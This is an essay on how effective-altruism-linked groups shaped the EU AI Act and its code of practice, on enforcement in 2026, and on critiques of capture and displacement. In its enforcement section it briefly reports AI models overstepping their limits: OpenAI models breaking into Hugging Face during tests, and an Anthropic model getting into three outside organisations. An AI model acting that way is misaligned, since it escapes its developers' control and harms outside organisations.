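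Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat to lobbying. It found that by mid-October 2023, members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and only about a tenth with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures measure access rather than persuasiveness, and a well-prepared nonprofit may get more out of one meeting than a trade association gets out of seven. Still, they make it hard to conclude that EA-linked groups had captured EU policymaking.

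### What the advocates and companies wanted in the trilogues

In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute sent the negotiators its detailed requests. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, supported Article 28b but wanted it to apply to every general-purpose system. They argued that if foundation models faced heavier duties than other general-purpose systems, a developer might stop letting small European firms build on its model to avoid those duties. They also asked for independent assessment, a new EU agency, and "know your customer" checks, under which developers would find out what their customers were doing with a model and cut off dangerous uses. One effective altruist had suggested something close to these checks online in 2021, but Microsoft and OpenAI already supported some version of them, so the idea was not unique to effective altruists.

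The Future Society, a think tank partly funded by donors who worry about AI catastrophe, wanted a tiered system with the strictest duties for the most capable models. It estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top tier. By October the Council was considering such a tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside experts. The timing is consistent with the think tank having had influence, but companies were also discussing tiers. In September Google wrote that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft told governments in October that duties should apply only to the most capable models.

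Tiered rules suited groups with very different aims. The Future Society mainly wanted strict rules for the top tier, while Microsoft's priority was to keep the bottom tier free of rules. The EA-linked groups disagreed among themselves, as the Future of Life Institute had argued against splitting general-purpose AI into classes with different burdens.

The companies went into much more detail than the nonprofits could. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft asked negotiators to exempt models that were not on the market and to remove references to independent experts. In August, the US government suggested that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

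### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether the Act would pass.

France and Germany had start-ups to protect. The French company Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and one of its advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, argued that the Act would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Both governments had their own reasons to worry about falling behind the United States and did not need prompting from Google, although the American companies would also have benefited from weaker rules.

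The Future of Life Institute ran a public campaign against the three governments. The institute's newsletter that month, *Save the EU AI Act*, blamed two years of lobbying by American companies and, more recently, French and German ones. It promoted a poll by YouGov and Control AI, another group worried about extinction, in which over 80% of Europeans supported regulation. Risto Uuk of the institute wrote with Tallinn that exempting foundation models would hurt start-ups, because the burden would fall on the small firms using the models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which has 45,000 member companies, agreed.

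That was probably the best argument available because it addressed the three governments' own concerns, and it had little to do with human extinction. There is no public evidence that the campaign changed any government's position, and the Parliament had already shown that it would walk away from talks.

### The December 2023 deal

Late on 8 December, negotiators agreed to keep binding rules for all general-purpose models and add stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". In November, Corporate Europe Observatory had prematurely written that the companies had largely succeeded in preventing rules for foundation models.

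| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI broadly | Future of Life Institute; AI Now Institute and allies | Yes |
| Put the duties in the Act itself | Future of Life Institute | Yes, with the details in a code of practice |
| Stricter duties for the most capable models | The Future Society | Yes |
| No escape for developers who disclaim high-risk uses | Future of Life Institute; AI Now Institute and allies | Yes, for the duties on models |
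| Independent assessment | Future of Life Institute | No general requirement |
| Checks on customers | Future of Life Institute | No |
| A new EU agency | Future of Life Institute | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly; developers run their own tests |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely |
| Drop the copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft and Meta | No |

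On this list, the Future of Life Institute got much of what it wanted on which models the law covers, but little on outside checks. The lack of outside assessments was a serious loss, since Brakel and Uuk had written that trusting companies to police themselves would not protect people. Other groups also had influence. Publishers and artists wanted the copyright duties, and EA-linked groups had little to do with those rules.

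The final definition of a general-purpose model resembles the institute's proposal. Both refer to a wide range of distinct tasks and apply however the developer puts the model on the market. But Brakel and Uuk built theirs by combining the Council's and Parliament's texts, so the shared wording could easily have come from those. A better clue to their influence is the treatment of training data. Parliament had defined these models by the scale of their training data, and Brakel and Uuk objected. The final Act makes the change they asked for, mentioning large-scale data only as an example of how a developer might train such a model, though any competent engineer could have raised the same objection.

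AI safety ideas are most clearly visible in the Act's preamble, which lists possible systemic risks including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models, along with bias and disinformation. Few European officials would have put self-copying models in a law in 2021. Most of the list, however, closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published on 30 October 2023. If EA-linked researchers were responsible for the idea's inclusion, they achieved it by making the idea respectable internationally, much as they had before the Bletchley summit, and not necessarily by lobbying in Brussels.

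### How much the EA-linked groups changed

Governments had already been negotiating over general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot was not the reason the Council's text covered it. But ChatGPT's release led Parliament to want duties in the Act itself instead of a promise to decide later. Without it, the chapter might well have remained a paragraph asking the Commission to consider the matter.

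The rapporteurs would probably have wanted rules for these models in 2023 whatever the Future of Life Institute did. ChatGPT was getting heavy press coverage, Gebru and her allies were asking for rules, and small European firms did not want to carry the legal risk for American products. The chapter had so many supporters that it would probably have been adopted without any one of these groups.

EA-linked groups had more influence earlier, in 2021 and 2022, when few organisations in Brussels worked seriously on general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute had people who could draft legal text on it, and kept the subject under discussion while most politicians were arguing about facial recognition. The Future Society and others who wanted special treatment for the most dangerous models probably also had some influence on the stricter tier, although nobody has published a draft that would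 prove it.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

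Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act does not say how general a model must be. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, far beyond what ordinary fine-tuning needs. Most firms that adapt a model therefore have no duties under this chapter.

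### The systemic risk threshold

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Meta's Llama 3.1 had already crossed in 2024. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

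A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. The Act has no revenue condition like the one in SB 53, so it covers a small company with a very large model.

Who chose the 10^25 threshold is not documented. President Biden's executive order had used 10^26 five weeks before the deal, so negotiators were already familiar with computation thresholds. The EU's lower threshold was stricter, and low enough to cover at least some models from 2023.

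Providers of these models have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires companies to reduce the risks, not just to publish a plan and follow it. The Act is less clear about how far they must reduce them, which is why the code of practice matters.

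### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act left the practical details to a voluntary code. A company that follows the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must convince the Commission by other means. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024, and they wrote three drafts and a final version with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

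Some of the people who led the safety chapter had ties to effective altruism. Yoshua Bengio, whose institute had once received an Open Philanthropy grant, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, worked at GovAI, an EA-funded research group. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of Bengio's vice-chairs, had worked on AI safety for the British government, which is not itself an EA tie. The governance group's chair, Marietje Schaake, was a former Dutch member of the European Parliament with no evident EA tie. Rishi Bommasani, who later led the writing of California's expert report, helped with the transparency rules, and legal scholars led the work on copyright.

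The effective altruism movement had failed to get outside assessment into the Act, but some of its sympathisers helped write the voluntary code that explained the Act. The chairs' influence over the code was limited because they had to stay within the Act, the Commission could reject their text, and the code would be useless if no company signed it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model developers had been able to attend special workshops with the chairs, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings. The two groups argued that this had weakened the code. Because regulators need to talk to the few companies that know how these models work, they also have reason to give those companies' critics equal time.

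The drafts got weaker in some respects and narrower in others. Large-scale discrimination was among the main systemic risks in the early drafts, and the chairs dropped it from that list in March 2025. The final list has four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

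Signatories must still consider whether a model creates other risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over these. The first three items on the shortened list are standard concerns of EA-funded safety research. The cut left the code closer to the movement's priorities, and critics such as Gebru had good reason to be disappointed. This doesn't show that EA-linked chairs wanted the cut. Companies had lobbied against broad lists of risks, and a shorter list was cheaper to comply with.

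The chairs also recovered part of what the Future of Life Institute had lost in 2023. The code calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It also sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

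### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed within weeks, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that France and Germany had wanted to protect from binding rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers did not sign.

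Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that the code placed some burden on companies, even though others signed. Much of it was familiar to the largest companies, which had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A company that declined to sign still had to obey the Act.

The code's supporters sometimes imply that it has slightly more legal force than it does. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, explains that only official European standards give a company a legal presumption that it complies. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the code instead.

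### The 2026 amendments

By 2026 European leaders were much more worried about competitiveness than in 2023, and they reopened the Act. Parliament approved the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the final regulation to 8 July and its publication to 24 July. The regulation took effect three days after publication.

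The delays affected the rules for high-risk uses, which had been the centre of the Commission's original proposal. Legislators postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and education by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. They did so partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines, so companies had no agreed way to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, notes that legislators did not roll back anything already in force. They also added bans on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

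The Digital Omnibus left the general-purpose chapter's main duties and enforcement date intact, and it gave the Commission more power. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Commission's AI Office now has sole oversight of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance.

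This result favoured the priorities of EA-linked groups over those of many digital rights groups, which cared more about hiring software and police use of AI. But practical reasons, rather than lobbying, could explain it. The general-purpose rules already applied, and companies had a finished code to follow. Only a few very rich firms faced the hardest duties, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of ordinary businesses.

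### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to correct a problem, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

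The Commission has few people to enforce these rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, about a third of the number of technical staff that Britain's institute had in 2025. The Commission can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In July it adopted procedural rules for testing models, including through the interfaces that developers sell to customers, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

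OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the powers took effect. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The DIGITAL SME Alliance, the Future of Life Institute's ally in 2023, described Europe's response as "silence". A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

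The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their special duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in these matters and had found the office very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the questions covered protection against theft by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, because many had published little or nothing about their training data. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined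 for not answering.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic over a model that had got into three outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. No fine is publicly known so far.

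The investigations may show how much Microsoft's 2023 request mattered. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it exempts research and testing before that point. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the Act therefore doesn't cover the two incidents, because both happened during tests. In OpenAI's case, the Commission could reasonably reply that one of the models, which Stan identifies as the company's flagship, Sol, may already have been on sale in Europe. If it was, OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. That argument is much harder to make for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the least power over a model while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

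## Whether the influence favoured AI companies or displaced other concerns

Civil society groups and AI ethics researchers make two main criticisms of effective altruists' influence on these laws and institutes. The first, capture, is that EA-linked funders are so close to AI companies that they promote rules which protect those companies from competitors. The second, displacement, is that focusing on catastrophe leaves less attention for people whom AI already harms through discrimination, surveillance or worse working conditions.

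### Ties between funders and companies

The capture argument needs three premises:

1. EA-linked funders have financial or personal ties to AI companies.
2. Those ties affect what the groups they fund ask governments to do.
3. The resulting rules cost the companies' competitors more than they cost the companies.

In 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered a bigger arrangement, with $10 million a year for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, though a close partnership can also influence the funder.

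Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, like his fellow OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, lived with Karnofsky and advised the funder, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure made the conflict of interest public but did not remove it.

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, by which time the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Bankman-Fried no longer has a tie to Anthropic. The FTX stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers (Fortune, 2025).

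Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own no part of OpenAI. According to Forbes, Tuna said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer stand to profit personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value still means more money for the causes they support.

Effective altruism also has closer social ties with Anthropic than with its rivals. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

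### What the groups and the companies asked for

If the second premise were true, the groups would generally want what the companies wanted.

| Measure | EA-linked groups | Companies | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Supplied advisers and staff; many advocates also wanted binding rules | Six leading companies endorsed it | Mostly taxpayers |
| US reporting rule, 2023 | RAND recommended some provisions; one of its scientists had wanted licensing | Leading companies had already promised to test models and share information | Developers above 10^26 operations |
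| SB 1047 | Co-sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then called it good on balance | Developers spending over $100 million on training a model |
| SB 53 | Co-sponsored it | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted only federal standards | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million |
| EU general-purpose AI rules | The Future of Life Institute wanted outside assessment of all such models; The Future Society wanted stricter duties for the most capable | Google and Microsoft wanted duties only for the most capable; Meta later refused to sign the code | All providers, but mainly those above 10^25 operations |

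Effective altruist groups and AI companies agreed most about the British institute, which cost the companies almost nothing, and least about SB 1047, which could have cost them a lot. The companies' wishes matched what governments adopted more closely than they matched what the groups asked for. The EU was an exception, because it passed binding rules that several companies had tried to weaken or prevent.

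The old grant to OpenAI did not create a lasting alliance. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors.

A better test came in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Both would require outside evaluators to check AI companies for catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

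The draft would also have made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

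Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing because people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it. Brian Merchant (2026), a technology critic with no evident EA tie, also attacked the bill in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accusing Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

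The reaction is strong evidence against the idea that EA funding keeps recipients quiet about Anthropic. Hashim's publication, Transformer, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. But a funder doesn't have to tell its grantees what to say if it chooses ones that already agree with it. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She offers no proof of this motive, and the funder may think that protests don't work. Still, groups that test models have found it much easier to get EA funding than groups that want companies to stop building them.

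People inside AI safety now make the charge of capture too. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the article, has also run Dan Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety once depended heavily on Open Philanthropy funding.

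### Which firms would pay

The third premise, that these rules protect established companies, is mostly false. Such rules usually impose costs on newcomers, but SB 1047 and SB 53 exempted small developers from most or all of their duties, and the EU places its strictest duties on the makers of the largest models. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few companies that have to pay the costs of complying.

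The rules could still help the biggest companies against medium-sized ones. If compliance cost $5 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer that had just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.01% from one with revenue of $50 billion. SB 1047's duty of care for modified copies would also have burdened Meta, which let anyone download its models, more than Anthropic, which did not.

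Some proposals that governments rejected would have protected the leading companies more than the ones they adopted. The Center for AI Safety's early threshold of 10^23 operations and Jeff Alstott's licensing plan could each have kept smaller firms out of the market. Critics were right to worry about these ideas, though nobody has shown that the Center or Alstott wanted to help a particular company.

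### Who will pay the people who check Anthropic

The capture argument is more convincing about the future, because Anthropic's staff may soon provide much of the money for AI safety. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the pledges worth about $96 billion if the founders still owned the same share of the company. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in total.

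Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the writing of its latest safety policy. The policy recommends outside reviews and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews.

Safety nonprofits can manage this conflict, at least in part. METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. But when Transformer checked in March, the Center for AI Safety and two other safety nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

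Redwood Research, which also investigated the break-in, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares become the main source instead, a fall in their price would also cut the budget for checking AI companies.

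Alexander Berger replies that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and that the experts it trains could later work for regulators. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is true of its funding so far, but it will be harder to say if Anthropic's staff become its main donors, and Smith calls the organisation a favourite of the company's executives. So the charge that EA-linked groups designed past laws to protect AI companies is weak, but these groups' growing dependence on money from Anthropic is a real problem.

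### The case for displacement

The displacement argument also has three premises:

1. Legislators, officials and funders have limited time and money for AI.
2. Concern about catastrophe uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. People therefore get less protection from those harms.

Nobody disputes the first claim, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has made a detailed case for the other two. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that under longtermist reasoning no present injustice can outweigh even a 1% chance of extinction. They conclude that the two sets of concerns can't share a budget fairly, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that such probabilities are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies, and that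 stories about superintelligence suit companies because they don't threaten current profits.

Their argument works against people who decide by adding up the welfare of all future generations, but it doesn't apply to an official who expects AI-assisted cyberattacks next year or to anyone who fears a disaster within their own lifetime. Loi and colleagues also accept that some catastrophic risks deserve attention now, and say the companies are justified in testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They suggest that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster, though they admit that this needs more research. For example, violations of rights could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

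Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies deliberately exaggerate future dangers to make present ones look small. He argues that this strategy is new, whereas tobacco companies in the 1950s asked for more research whenever somebody found that smoking was harmful. He notes that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in September 2023, praised voluntary American rules moments later, and within months wanted a weaker AI Act.

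The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory less well than he suggests. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on stricter rules for general-purpose models than the Commission had originally proposed, and the big delays to the AI Act came in 2026. Some executives also made the displacement argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Kayser-Bril's article is about the companies and doesn't mention effective altruism, so even if he is right about their motives, the EA-linked groups may have had different ones.

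Critics made similar complaints before the Bletchley summit. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, the editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The summit's programme gave the critics some support, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation, but the government still had to choose what leaders would discuss in two days.

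*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers. It argues that both sides of this debate neglect poorer countries, citing misinformation in Kenya as an example.

### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk from AI make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third sampled only Americans, and the second sampled Americans and Britons equally.

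Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The third study asked for all three ratings.

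The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

In the second study, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third, larger study found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

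These experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make ordinary people less concerned about biased software, but they can't show how legislators divide their time. Participants read a few headlines once and rated each danger separately, so they could become more worried about all of them. Committees and funders have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly concludes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

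### Legislators' time and funders' money

The debate about catastrophe did not stop policymakers from acting on other AI concerns, though they might have done more without it. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models, and California passed other AI bills in the same session as the fight over SB 1047.

The evidence on money is similar. In August 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

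These sums are small next to the roughly $400 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. If it had never taken up AI, its money would more likely have gone to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare than to work on algorithmic bias. But groups working on present harms could still lose influence without losing any funding, because the side with more money can train more experts and put more of them in front of ministers.

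### Allies in labour and consumer groups

Advocates of laws on catastrophic AI risk can also point to their allies. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and California's labour federation supported both. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, supported SB 53. In Brussels, even critics of effective altruism such as Timnit Gebru wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models.

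These alliances show that people can campaign about both kinds of harm, but labour got little in return from the bills. SB 1047 did nothing about voice copying, the actors' union's main worry, and SB 53's new whistleblower protections don't cover most workers.

Displacement is easiest to see in Britain's institute and the EU code, where bias and discrimination lost their place but weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control remained. EA-linked people had helped provide a method and trained staff for work on the remaining subjects, which made them easier to keep. But ministers and companies had their own reasons to want the cuts, and no public record shows an EA-linked group asking for either cut.

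## Attacks on effective altruism and the fight over federal preemption

Critics on the left think effective altruists are too close to AI companies, while the Trump administration accuses them of frightening people into accepting rules that would hold American companies back. In 2024, lobbyists in Washington mostly argued against licensing frontier models, but by September 2026 the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name. In between, the White House and Republicans in Congress tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, which threatened SB 53 and similar laws.

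### The campaign against licensing in 2024

Licensing looked possible in 2023. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had a plan for it, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation.

By spring 2024, Politico reported, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists told members of Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would let China take America's lead in AI. They had commercial reasons to say so. Nvidia sells the chips that train frontier models, and Meta gave away models that a licensing agency might have kept off the internet.

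Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, talked with IBM and its allies for months. That April he called licensing "the wrong path". He also said his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks, which he said did not include "an army of evil robots". Lieu, his co-chair, said being scared was not enough to write a law and he would need to know which harm it was supposed to prevent. Senator Todd Young thought the government's existing steps were mostly appropriate, although his office had hosted a Horizon fellow.

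It is hard to say how much of this the lobbyists caused. Lieu's question was fair, and advocates of licensing had no dramatic incident to point to in 2024. But none of the arguments Politico reported depended on who had funded the other side. Critics in Washington still mainly treated effective altruists as people with a mistaken view about AI, while opponents of SB 1047 in California were already also attacking the sponsors' donors.

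### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the complaint about donors. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations and her estimate of how much four donors had given, much of it for research.

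Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. This is poor evidence because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. A better test would be whether people trust AI more in rich democracies where these donors have spent little.

Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human lives, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks. It said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and it called the work it supported nonpartisan. The reply did not address Sacks's better point, that many apparently separate groups depend on a few donors.

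Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a more direct answer. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support that claim. Adelstein also said that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people worry about it. Similarly, Sacks's career in venture capital gave him an interest in light regulation, but that does not make him wrong.

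### The Pentagon and the White House in September 2026

In mid-September 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission. On its face, Hegseth's complaint is about pressure on the armed forces rather than safety tests or state laws, so the officials didn't all have the same grievance.

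The movement is an easy target for a Republican administration. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% leaned left and the average age was about 32, and some members have argued for open borders. Forlini thinks officials attacked EA to discredit broader worries about AI before those worries led to legislation. That is plausible, because the warnings that month also came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is harder to dismiss than an obscure movement and whose company had fought EA-linked groups over SB 1047.

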